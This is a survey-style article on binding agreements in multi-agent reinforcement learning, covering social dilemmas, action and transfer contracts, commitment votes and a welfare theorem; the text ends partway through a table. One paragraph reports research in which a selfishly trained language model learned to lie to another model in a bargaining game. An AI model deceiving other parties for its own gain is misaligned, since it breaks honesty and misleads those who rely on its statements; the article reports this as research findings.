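# Learned commitments, contracts and binding agreements in multi-agent reinforcement learning

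## Social dilemmas, learning agents and agreements that bind

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. When the agents' interests partly conflict, they often settle on behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. One remedy, drawn from law and economics, is to let the agents make binding agreements. They might sign contracts, pay each other for useful work, or hand their decisions to a third party.

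### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting (taking the action that is better for itself), but all agents do better if everyone cooperates (takes the action that is better for the group) than if everyone defects. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
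|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, uses a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, which makes it the dominant action. If both players defect, they get 1 each, whereas they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

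A player may defect out of greed, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 2, or out of fear, because defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, require at least one of these motives for a game to count as a social dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Stag Hunt has only fear, since a player who trusts the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

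### Why independent learners defect

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. Multiplying out the table gives agent 1 an expected payoff of

$$1 - p + 2q.$$

Agent 1 controls only $p$, and its payoff falls as $p$ rises, whatever the value of $q$, so every learning step pushes $p$ down. Agent 2 pushes $q$ down for the same reason, which lowers agent 1's payoff by twice as much as agent 1 gains from an equal drop in $p$. Both agents end with a payoff of 1. If they learned from the sum of their payoffs, $2 + p + q$, the same procedure would push both probabilities up.

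Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that learns this way a naive learner. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the adjustable parameters of the two policies, $V^1$ for agent 1's expected total reward and $\delta$ for the step size. Agent 1 then updates by

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

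The derivative holds $\theta^2$ fixed, so agent 1 treats agent 2 as a static part of the environment even though agent 2 is also learning. Researchers call this independent learning.

Repeating the game can help players cooperate, because each can answer defection with defection. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But across 50 training runs of the repeated game, Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection. Pairs of agents learned tit-for-tat when each agent's update also accounted for its effect on the other's next learning step.

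Language models start from a different place, since their training data is full of human cooperation. It does not protect them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each on its own reward, in three two-player games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all the models began above the payoff of mutual defection and drifted down towards it. (Without any such training, most recent models already defect in one-shot dilemmas, as Tewolde and colleagues report.)

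Rewarding every agent for the group's total works as long as one party trains all the agents. In one of the games that Piche and colleagues used, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth more to one of them. Agents trained on their own reward averaged 27.5 a round against each other, and agents trained on the joint reward averaged 49.9. When the researchers paired the two kinds, the agents trained on the joint reward fell to 17.5 and the others got 50.6. An owner who expects their agent to meet other people's agents therefore has little reason to train it on the joint reward. Binding agreements are attractive here because they change which actions serve an agent's own interest without making the agent less selfish. The same researchers tried a rival approach, training agents to reciprocate, with fair success, though 2 of their 8 training runs still collapsed into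 greedy play.

### Markov games and equilibrium

Most of the experiments use games that last many steps. In a Markov game, the agents' joint actions at each step determine each agent's reward and, perhaps with some chance involved, the next state of the world. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, specify such a game by six things: the possible states $S$, the state $s_0$ in which play begins, the joint actions $\mathbf{A}$ open to the agents, a rule $T$ for moving from one state to the next, the rewards $\mathbf{R}$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\pi$ stands for everyone's policies together, agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ the value

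$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

Welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards, $W^{\pi}(s) = \sum_i V_i^{\pi}(s)$.

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0),$$

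with $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to pass the same test from every state $s$ the game could reach, including states that the agents' actual play never visits.

Subgame perfection is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, and it matters for contracts because it rules out empty threats. Suppose one agent's policy is never to clean a river, even under a contract that would pay it well for cleaning, and a second agent therefore offers no contract. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the contract were in force, the first agent would do better to clean and collect the money. Subgame perfection requires each agent's policy to be a best response even in situations that are never reached, so it excludes this equilibrium.

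The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who sticks to this earns $2/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A player who defects now earns 3 once and then 1 in every later round, or $3 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation holds when $\gamma \ge 1/2$, that is, when the next round counts at least half as much as this one. Defecting in every round is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium at any $\gamma$. Theory can show that an agreement is stable once the agents reach it, but finding out whether they reach it requires training them.

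### Cleanup and Harvest

Two small grid worlds are the usual test beds. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced both for groups of five agents. In each, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows their growth, which stops entirely once pollution passes a threshold. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a seven-player version where that threshold is 40%. Cleaning earns no reward and only works at close range, so under the rules in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a cleaner has to leave the field while the others go on eating. Hughes and colleagues start each episode with the water just past the threshold, so no apples grow until someone cleans.

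In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare for the rest of the episode. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group does best if everyone leaves some apples on the trees.

Independent learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained on their own reward with agents that all received the group's reward, using *SocialJax*, a fast software suite of social dilemma games. In Cleanup, the mean return was 0 for agents trained on their own reward and 970 for those trained on the group's. In the open version of Harvest, the corresponding means were 67 and 420.

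Agents defect for different reasons in Cleanup and Harvest. Guo and colleagues found that the motive in Cleanup is greed. At least three agents must clean before apples grow, and once enough do, an extra agent earns more by staying in the orchard. A lone agent that tries cleaning gets no apples, which helps to explain the zero. In Harvest the motive is fear, because a single defector that strips the patches ruins the returns of all the others. An agreement to protect the apples in Harvest therefore needs nearly every agent to sign, whereas in Cleanup it may be enough to reward a few agents for cleaning.

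Scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Hughes and colleagues gave agents a beam for fining one another. In the Melting Pot version, an agent hit by the beam is removed for 50 steps. Christoffersen and colleagues removed the beam entirely, which is a large change because the beam is itself a means of enforcement.

### Promising, being punished for breach, being unable to breach

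The weakest kind of agreement is a promise with nothing to back it. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs, commit nobody and cannot be checked by an outsider. Cheap talk can help players whose interests mostly coincide, such as two people who only need to settle on the same meeting place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, saying "I will cooperate" does not change the payoffs, so defecting remains dominant. Similarly, Piche and colleagues observed selfishly trained models in the coin game telling each other truthfully how much they valued the coins, then claiming all of them anyway. An agent trained against a fixed, larger model learned to lie, sometimes insisting that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along with it.

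A stronger kind of agreement holds because an agent that breaches it, by failing to do what it agreed to, faces a sanction, which is a loss of payoff. The other party may impose the sanction by withdrawing future cooperation, as in the repeated game above, or an institution may levy a fine. Defecting gains a player 1 in the running example, so a fine $F$ that the institution collects with probability $d$ deters breach only if $dF > 1$. If the institution catches half the offenders, the fine has to exceed 2. The agent can still breach the agreement, and will do so whenever the expected sanction is smaller than the gain from defecting.

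The strictest agreements are those an agent cannot break. The game's code can enforce them by removing every action except the agreed one, or by leaving the actions free and making payment automatic. Christoffersen and colleagues chose automatic payment, so an agent can still defect but cannot keep the money if it does. They note that under their scheme "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract".

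A binding commitment does not by itself solve the dilemma. If one player irrevocably commits to cooperating, the other can still earn 3 by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, which fail here, from conditional ones of the form "I cooperate if you do", which can succeed. Legal contracts have a similar effect because they bind no one until every party consents. Consent depends on the outside option, which is what an agent gets if no agreement is made. In the running example that is 1, and a selfish player should refuse any deal worth less.

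### Forms of binding

The experiments bind agents in five main ways, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to show each one.

| Form | What it does | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Action contract | Fixes which actions the signers will take | Both sign, and cooperating is the only move left: 2 each |
| Transfer contract | Leaves actions free but moves reward between signers | A defector pays the other player 1.5, so a lone defector ends with 1.5 instead of 3 |
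| Mediator | Acts for the agents who choose to delegate to it | It cooperates if both delegate and defects on behalf of a lone delegator, so delegating never pays less than acting alone |
| Reward exchange | Each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and gives the rest to the others | If each keeps half, a lone defector again ends with 1.5 |
| Sanction | Puts a cost on breach or on failing to contribute | Any certain fine above 1 makes cooperating the better choice |

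Action contracts were tested early on in the "alliance dilemma", where two players in a three-player contest gain by joining forces. These contracts are inherently limited because, as Christoffersen and colleagues point out, no selfish agent would agree to clean the river in Cleanup for nothing in return. Transfer contracts address this by transferring reward to the cleaner. The same researchers proved that, in fully observed games where one agent proposes the contract, a rich enough set of transfer contracts makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium welfare-maximizing.

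Each of these mechanisms can be assessed by how much it improved on the same agents without it, how agents exploited it, and who or what enforced the agreement. Independent learners in Cleanup score zero, so beating them is easy, and the gap to the best possible welfare is a more informative measure. Agents may exploit a mechanism by drafting terms that favour themselves, by following the letter of a deal but not its intent, or by leaving the burden to others. The enforcer could be a judge, an institution or the other agents. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, it is the game's own code, which applies every transfer without error and requires nothing from the agents.

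## Contracts that fix actions: alliances in three-player games

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gave learning agents action contracts in three-player competitive games where the payoffs always add up to the same total. Game theorists treat such games as zero-sum because subtracting a constant from every payoff brings the total to zero without changing anyone's incentives. The group as a whole can't gain from cooperating, but two players can gain by acting together to take the third player's share.

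### Alliance dilemmas

When the third player sticks to one policy, the other two are left with an ordinary two-player game. If that game is a social dilemma, each potential ally has a reason to defect, and Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They use the usual test for a social dilemma, with greed or fear as the motive for defecting. They call the dilemma strict if mutual cooperation is also better than taking turns to exploit each other.

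To estimate how common alliance dilemmas are, the researchers drew 1,000 random games in which each of three players picks action 0 or action 1. If all three pick the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, one player picks differently from the other two. That player gets $p$ if it picked 1 or $q$ if it picked 0, and the other two split the rest of a prize of 1. In each game, the researchers tried 11 policies for the third player, from never picking 0 to always picking it. At least one policy produced a dilemma in 54% of the games, and in 12% of those the dilemma was strict. Dilemmas were more common when the third player nearly always picked the same action. The 54% figure is generous because a single policy is enough for a game to count, but alliance dilemmas are clearly not rare among games this small.

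The Matching game is a simple member of this family, with $p = q = 0$. If one player picks a different action from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If the third player always picks 0, the other two face the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other picks 1 | Other picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick 1** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| **Pick 0** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

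Picking 1 is the cooperative action, since two players who both pick 1 isolate the third. The trouble is that a player who picks 1 alone gets 0, whereas picking 0 never pays less than 1/3. The motive for defecting is fear. And unlike in Stag Hunt, even a player who fully trusts the other gains nothing by cooperating, because it gets 1/2 either way. If the two players pick 1 with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the first player's expected payoff is

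$$\frac{y}{2} + \frac{(1-x)(1-y)}{3}.$$

This falls as $x$ rises, unless $y$ is exactly 1. Learning therefore pushes both probabilities down from any starting point except the alliance, where both players pick 1. The alliance is a Nash equilibrium and gives them 1/2 each, but learners that start anywhere else end up with 1/3 each.

Odd One Out reverses the rule, so a player who picks differently from both of the others takes the whole prize. If the third player always picks 0, the other two do best when each copies it three-quarters of the time, for an average of 3/8 each. Their motive for not copying is greed, since standing out can pay 1 and copying pays at most 1/3. Learning tends towards neither player ever copying the third, which leaves both with nothing, though small differences at the start can send the two players in very different directions. If all three players learn, two of them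 converge on the same action and the remaining player wins the prize.

Matching is a new form of the three-player majority vote, which *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They used the vote to show how different three-player games are from two-player ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can work out an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least the game's value, whatever the opponent does. In the majority vote, everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium and so is everyone picking 1. A player who has settled on 0 by practising against copies of itself will lose every round to two opponents who have settled on 1. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some symmetric games, no strategy guarantees a player an equal share when its opponents use fixed strategies that differ from each other. With three players, good play depends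 on what the others will do, and an agreement is one way to settle that in advance.

### The Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues then built a longer game called Gifting. Each of the three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On their turn, a player takes one of these chips and either gives it to another player or throws it away. After 15 turns, nobody has any of their own chips left, and whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, split equally if there is a tie. Everyone else gets 0.

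Always discarding is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the others will discard whatever happens, a player has no reason to do anything else, because a gift never adds to the giver's own pile and puts a rival further ahead. When all three discard, they finish with no chips and draw, and each receives 1/3.

If two players give each other all five of their chips, both finish with five and the third player with none, so the traders get 1/2 each, compared with 1/3 each when everyone discards. But one of them has to give first. If the other takes that chip and only discards from then on, as everyone else does, it finishes one chip ahead and takes the whole prize, and the giver gets 0. The payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed (betraying a partner pays more than swapping honestly) and fear (discarding together pays more than being betrayed).

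The researchers trained three independent learners on Gifting in ten runs. Discarding rose quickly, gifts fell to zero, and the games ended in three-way draws. The researchers then replaced one learner with a program that copied the first learner's actions. The first learner learned that its gifts were returned, and the pair got 1/2 each. The agents could benefit from a partner that already reciprocated, but they did not develop reciprocity among themselves.

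### Offers that have to match

The remedy was a contract channel, which runs alongside the game as follows.

1. At every step, each agent submits an offer. It names a partner, an action for that partner and an action that the agent itself promises to take. An agent may also offer nothing.
2. The environment compares the offers. If two agents have submitted the same contract, it becomes binding.
3. The environment enforces the contract by masking. An agent's neural network gives each possible action a score, which determines how likely the agent is to take it. The mask rules out every action except the promised one.
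4. At the next step, the agents observe which contracts were on offer.

Each network has one output for moves and another for offers, both trained on the game's reward. Agents get no reward for signing itself, so they sign only if it helps them win.

In the first experiment, two agents could make contracts and the third could not. The two learned to sign with each other and took 1/2 each, leaving the third with 0. In the second, all three could make contracts. Their rewards fluctuated during training as they competed for a place in the winning pair, while discards fell and the number of contracts rose. Over 50 games played after training, agents that signed more gifting contracts finished with more chips. This correlation is nearly automatic, since each signer of a contract to swap gifts receives a chip.

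Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips, which is zero without contracts and rises with them, to a country's economic output. They rightly advise treating this comparison with great caution. More chips change hands, but the prize is still 1, so the contracts only change who gets it and add nothing to welfare. Three identical agents who can all sign contracts should average 1/3 each, the same as they got by discarding, except that now one of them gets nothing each time. The experiment is good evidence that selfish agents can learn to use a binding contract, but it cannot show that contracts make a group better off.

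Allies in Gifting also have no say over how to divide the prize, because the rules split it equally. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) lets agents bargain over the division as well. In the simpler of its two games, each agent has a weight, and a team wins a reward of 1 if its combined weight is large enough. One agent proposes a team and a way of sharing the reward. If every other member accepts, the deal is final. Otherwise, the game picks a new proposer at random.

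After training, the shares won by Bachrach and colleagues' agents came close to the Shapley value, a standard measure of bargaining power. An agent's Shapley value here is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. In a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two can form a majority, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their unequal seats. The agents could turn a strong position into a larger share because their agreements covered the reward, whereas a contract that covers only actions doesn't change how the game distributes it.

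### Contracts backed by a penalty

Hughes and colleagues admit that masking is a "heavy-handed and invasive" way to make agents keep their promises. Courts generally let people break contracts and then make them pay. In a second version of the experiment, signers could therefore take any action, but had six steps to take the promised one. An agent that failed to do so lost 1 and could then sign new contracts.

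Betraying an ally in Gifting raises a player's payoff from 1/2 to at most 1, the whole prize. The penalty for betrayal is also 1, twice the largest possible gain, so an agent that understood the game would keep its word.

Getting agents to sign contracts was harder. They can avoid the penalty by keeping their promises or by never making any. Early in training they move almost at random, so they often break the contracts they sign. In six steps, each of the three players gets two turns, and on each turn a player can give a chip to one rival, give it to the other, or discard it. An agent moving at random misses a particular promised move on both turns with probability 4/9, for an expected loss of roughly 0.44, while a successful alliance is worth only 1/6 more than a three-way draw. The agents therefore learn that contracts are bad for them and stop offering any. By the time they play well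 enough to keep a promise, they no longer make any, so they never learn that signing has become worthwhile.

The researchers got round this by forcing contracts on the agents during training. At each step, if two agents are free of existing contracts, the environment picks a contract between them at random and makes each of them offer it with a probability of at least 0.5. The researchers call this a trembling hand, after the game theory term for players who sometimes act by mistake. The agents keep experiencing contracts as their play improves, and learn that a contract they can fulfil leaves them no worse off. They then begin to sign by choice. The researchers switched the forcing off when they measured performance.

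The agents first learned to sign contracts in which both sides promised not to give chips, which were easy to keep because the agents were discarding anyway. Later they discovered contracts for mutual gifts, under which two agents would end up with 1/2 each and the third with 0. They still gave away fewer chips than under masking. Hughes and colleagues think this is because the agents did not always honour their contracts, so some of the original fear and greed remained. If a player expects its partner to default sometimes, it has less reason to give first.

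This explanation is plausible and slightly discouraging, because the enforcement was about as favourable as it could be. The environment detected every breach, and the fine exceeded anything an agent could gain by cheating. The environment also made the agents sign contracts while they were learning. The researchers ran only one experiment of this kind, with one deadline and one size of penalty, so it is hard to know how much weaker the enforcement could be before the alliances failed.

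### Proposals followed by a vote

Two agents in Gifting form a contract only if they make the same offer at the same time. Matching offers gets harder as the number of possible actions grows, and each contract covers only a pair of agents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) separates proposing from agreeing. Each step of its Markov commitment game has three stages.

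1. Each agent proposes an action for itself only.
2. All agents see the full set of proposals, and each decides whether to commit to it.
3. If everyone commits, everyone takes the action they proposed. If anyone refuses, all the agents choose freely.

The environment again enforces the contracts. Each agent learns three policies: one for what to propose, one for when to commit, and one for how to act when there is no contract.

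In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can propose to cooperate, commit only if the other player has proposed the same, and defect if there is no deal. Two players who do this get 2 each on the payoffs used earlier. If one of them instead proposes to defect, or proposes to cooperate and then declines to commit, there is no deal, so the other player defects and the one who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the commitment game, and no outcome is better for both players. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so whether the agents reach the better one depends on how they learn.

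The learning method, called differentiable commitment learning, takes account of how an agent's proposal affects the votes of the others. Write $\mathbf{m}$ for the joint proposal and $\Psi(s, \mathbf{m})$ for the probability that all the agents commit to it in state $s$. Let $Q_i(s, \mathbf{m})$ be the total reward agent $i$ expects if they carry it out, and $\bar{Q}_i(s)$ what it expects if they all act freely, which is its outside option. The agent's value is then

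$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}}\Big[\bar{Q}_i(s) + \Psi(s, \mathbf{m})\big(Q_i(s, \mathbf{m}) - \bar{Q}_i(s)\big)\Big].$$

The term in the inner brackets is what the agent would gain from the deal, and $\Psi$ scales it by the chance that the deal goes through. If an agent proposes to defect against a cooperator, it stands to get 3 instead of 1. But the cooperator would get 0 instead of 1 and will refuse, so $\Psi$ will be close to 0. An independent learner can only discover this by having its proposals refused. In Zhu and colleagues' method, an agent calculates its update by differentiating through the other agents' commitment policies, so the update accounts for how changing its proposal would affect their votes.

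A vote is either yes or no, and a jump from one to the other gives the learner no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore use Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores for yes and no and then blends the two options instead of picking one. A small change in a proposal then produces a small change in the vote, which the learner can trace back to its own parameters. The policy for acting freely learns only from steps where the agents fail to agree, because it has no influence on the other steps.

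An agent needs to know another agent's policy to differentiate through it. In the centralised version, agents have direct access to each other's policies, which competing owners seem unlikely to allow. In the decentralised version, each agent estimates the others' policies. This version reached the same result as the centralised one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with larger swings during training.

An optional penalty also discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agents remain self-interested under this penalty because they can still refuse a deal. But each agent is penalized for other agents' losses as well as its own, so the training does give it some concern for the others. The version without the penalty is therefore a better test of how selfish agents behave.

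### How the voting scheme performed

The researchers compared their method with independent learners, mediators, and MOCA, Christoffersen and colleagues' procedure for training agents with transfer contracts. They averaged ten runs of each. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the one used earlier, with 3 subtracted from every payoff, so welfare is −2 when both players cooperate and −4 when both defect.

The agents trained by differentiable commitment learning reached −2 entirely through agreements, since their probability of cooperating without one fell to 0. The independent learners and the MOCA agents ended in mutual defection. A mediator trained only to maximize welfare came second, and one that also had to respect the agents' incentives settled on neither outcome.

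MOCA's failure here is weak evidence against transfer contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues had reached full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two, four and eight agents, using a range of contracts under which a defector transfers reward to the others. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a specific choice of contracts and hand-crafted rules. The comparison does show a practical advantage of action contracts. The possible proposals are the game's actions, so nobody has to design a set of contracts first.

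The second test was a 16-step game on a row of four squares, with two players starting at opposite ends. At each step, a player's reward is the distance it has advanced from its own end, minus twice the distance the other has advanced. Each player always does better individually by advancing, but if both advance all the way, each loses 3 per step, whereas both get 0 if they stay at their starting squares. The commitment learners gradually learned to stay there, and none of the rival methods did.

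In the third game, no single-round contract benefits both players. If they pick the same action, both get 0. If they pick different actions, one gets 2 and the other loses 1, so the player who would lose refuses the contract. The researchers therefore let agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to alternate, each losing 1 in one round and gaining 2 in the next, for an average of 1/2 per round. All the other methods earned much less.

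To test larger groups, Zhu and colleagues used a public goods game, in which each agent can pay into a common pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. Paying in 1 returns less than 1 to the payer, so a selfish agent pays nothing. They conclude that their method scales well, because agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals in groups of every size. The welfare results support this conclusion less strongly. Welfare would be 0.5 per agent if everyone paid in 1, so the average contribution is twice the welfare per agent.

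| Agents | Best possible welfare | Welfare reached | Total contribution implied | Fewest contributors who still gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.491 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.989 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.659 | 7.3 | 7 |

Groups of two and three did almost as well as possible, but groups of five and ten reached only 80% and 73% of the best welfare. In every case the total contribution is close to the minimum at which contributors still gain. With seven contributors in a group of ten, each contributor gains 0.05 and each of the other three gains 1.05. Selfish agents could be expected to reach this outcome because each writes only its own part of the plan. An agent can propose to contribute nothing, and the others will still sign as long as the plan is better than no deal. These runs included the optional penalty, but it protects agents only against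 deals that are worse than no deal.

There was a hint of this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trained agents refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect. Zhu and colleagues count this as robustness against malicious agents, though a partner that openly proposes to defect is about the easiest kind to refuse. But the agents were also willing to commit when they had proposed to defect and their partner to cooperate. With two players, the partner can veto such a deal. In a larger group, the contributors may have to accept a few free riders or get nothing.

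### Costly actions that nobody pays for

Christoffersen and colleagues object to action contracts because no selfish agent would agree to clean the river in Cleanup for nothing. This objection holds when one agent does all the cleaning, but it is less convincing for longer agreements. In the third game of Zhu and colleagues, the agents accepted a loss in one round because the same contract repaid them in the next, and a cleaning rota could work in the same way. There are no apples if nobody cleans, so an agent that spends half its time in the river and half in the orchard still does better than with no deal. However, a rota would be hard to specify, because a single action in Cleanup is one small movement and the contract would have to list hundreds of them for every agent. Otherwise, as Christoffersen and colleagues point out, the designer has to program "clean the river" by hand as something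 an agent can promise. Hughes and colleagues likewise expected contracts over single actions to be too fine-grained for grid worlds.

Turn-taking also requires that the agents can change places. In Emergency Merge, a traffic game that Christoffersen and colleagues designed, an ambulance is behind a line of slower cars where the road narrows. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. Welfare is highest if the cars let the ambulance through, but giving way makes them slightly worse off, and the ambulance will never be in front of them to return the favour. The cars would refuse any contract that only fixes how everyone drives, but they would accept one that also compensated them for waiting, as transfer contracts can.

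## Contracts that transfer reward: river cleaning, harvesting and traffic

Christoffersen and colleagues call their system of transfer contracts formal contracting. They developed it in *Get It in Writing*, a preprint later retitled *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022).

### A game with a contracting stage

A contract in this sense is a rule for moving reward. For every state $s$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$, it specifies an amount $\theta_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ that agent $i$ receives, or pays if the amount is negative. The amounts have to cancel out:

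$$\sum_i \theta_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = 0.$$

While the contract is in force, agent $i$ receives $R_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \theta_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ at each step. Any reward one agent gives up goes to another, so a contract can raise welfare only by changing how the agents behave.

The researchers add a contracting stage to the start of an ordinary Markov game:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a given set.
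2. All the other agents accept or reject it at the same time.
3. If everyone accepts, the contract applies for the rest of the game. A single rejection cancels it, and the agents play for their original rewards.
4. The agents play the game, and its code makes any transfers automatically.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract might require a defector to pay the other player an amount $f$. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

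| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | $f$, $3-f$ |
| **Defect** | $3-f$, $f$ | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns $3-f$, so cooperating is better if $f$ is above 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns $f$ and defecting earns 1, so the condition is the same. A payment of 1.5 makes cooperation better by 0.5 in both cases, and therefore dominant. Both agents then cooperate, so neither transfers any reward.

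Requiring everyone's consent also prevents a kind of free-riding. An agent in Cleanup would benefit if the others gave some of their reward to the cleaner while it ate apples and contributed nothing. If the others could go ahead without it, it would have a much stronger incentive to refuse the contract. But because one refusal cancels the contract for everyone, the agent has to choose between contributing its share and having no contract.

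### The welfare theorem

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that a rich enough set of contracts makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium welfare-maximizing when a contract can depend on the full state and on every agent's action. The proof compares the most the proposer could get with what it can secure.

Let $W^*$ be the highest welfare the game allows, and let $\bar{V}_j$ be agent $j$'s outside option, here the total reward it expects if everyone plays without a contract. Agent 1 is the proposer. Every other agent can get its outside option by rejecting, so it never accepts less. The proposer can get at most what is left:

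$$V_1 \le W^* - \sum_{j \ne 1} \bar{V}_j.$$

The next step is to find a contract that brings the proposer as close to this limit as it likes. Take a plan for the whole group that achieves $W^*$ and prescribes one action for each agent in each state. Under a suitable contract, any agent that departs from the plan pays a large penalty to the others. The contract also includes a fixed payment at every step between the proposer and each other agent. If agent $j$ would earn $V_j^*$ by following the plan without payments, it receives

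$$c_j = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar{V}_j + \varepsilon - V_j^*\right)$$

per step, or pays that amount to the proposer if $c_j$ is negative. Over the whole game, this brings the agent's total to $\bar{V}_j + \varepsilon$, slightly more than its outside option. The payment is the same whatever anyone does, so it has no effect on incentives once the contract is in force.

The penalty has to outweigh anything an agent could gain by departing from the plan, including penalties it might later collect from others. A finite penalty is enough. An agent that follows the plan is never penalized, so its future reward has a floor that doesn't depend on the penalty's size. The group's total reward is also limited, because the transfers cancel out. Since no agent can fall below its floor, the limit on the total also puts a ceiling on each agent's reward. If the penalty is large enough compared with the gap between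 floor and ceiling, departing from the plan leaves an agent worse off in every state.

Each of the other agents gains $\varepsilon$ by accepting, and the proposer keeps the rest. The proposer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as it likes, so in every equilibrium it gets at least the limit, because otherwise it could do better by offering a contract of this kind. If the proposer reaches its limit while the others get at least their outside options, the rewards must add up to $W^*$.

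This argument requires deviations to be detectable, which means that the contract can tell from the state and the actions who departed from the plan. In a fully observed game it always can. If a contract could depend only on how dirty the river was, it could not single out the one cleaner in a pair who had stopped working. (The code must also never misread an action.)

The contract in the proof would be very long because it must specify the best action for every agent in every state. Somebody must therefore solve the group's planning problem before the agents negotiate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* objects that contracts over joint actions are burdensome to specify for every state, and paying agents to follow a complete plan requires as much detail as obliging them to follow it.

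In the journal version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) added a result for less complete sets of contracts. Richer sets lead to higher welfare, even if the agents can't observe everything. As in the proof, if contracts can include fixed payments, the proposer keeps whatever remains after the others receive their outside options, so it picks the available contract with the highest welfare. A larger set may contain a better contract, but learning agents take longer to search it. Haupt and colleagues therefore treat the choice of contract set as depending on how much exploration the agents can manage.

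### When no single vote matters

The proof assumes that an agent will accept any contract that makes it better off. This is safe with two agents, because the proposer needs only one other agent's consent, but it isn't safe with three. Suppose agents 2 and 3 vote on a contract that would give each of them $\varepsilon$ more than its outside option. Their gains are as follows, with agent 2's first.

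| | Agent 3 accepts | Agent 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 accepts** | $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 2 rejects** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

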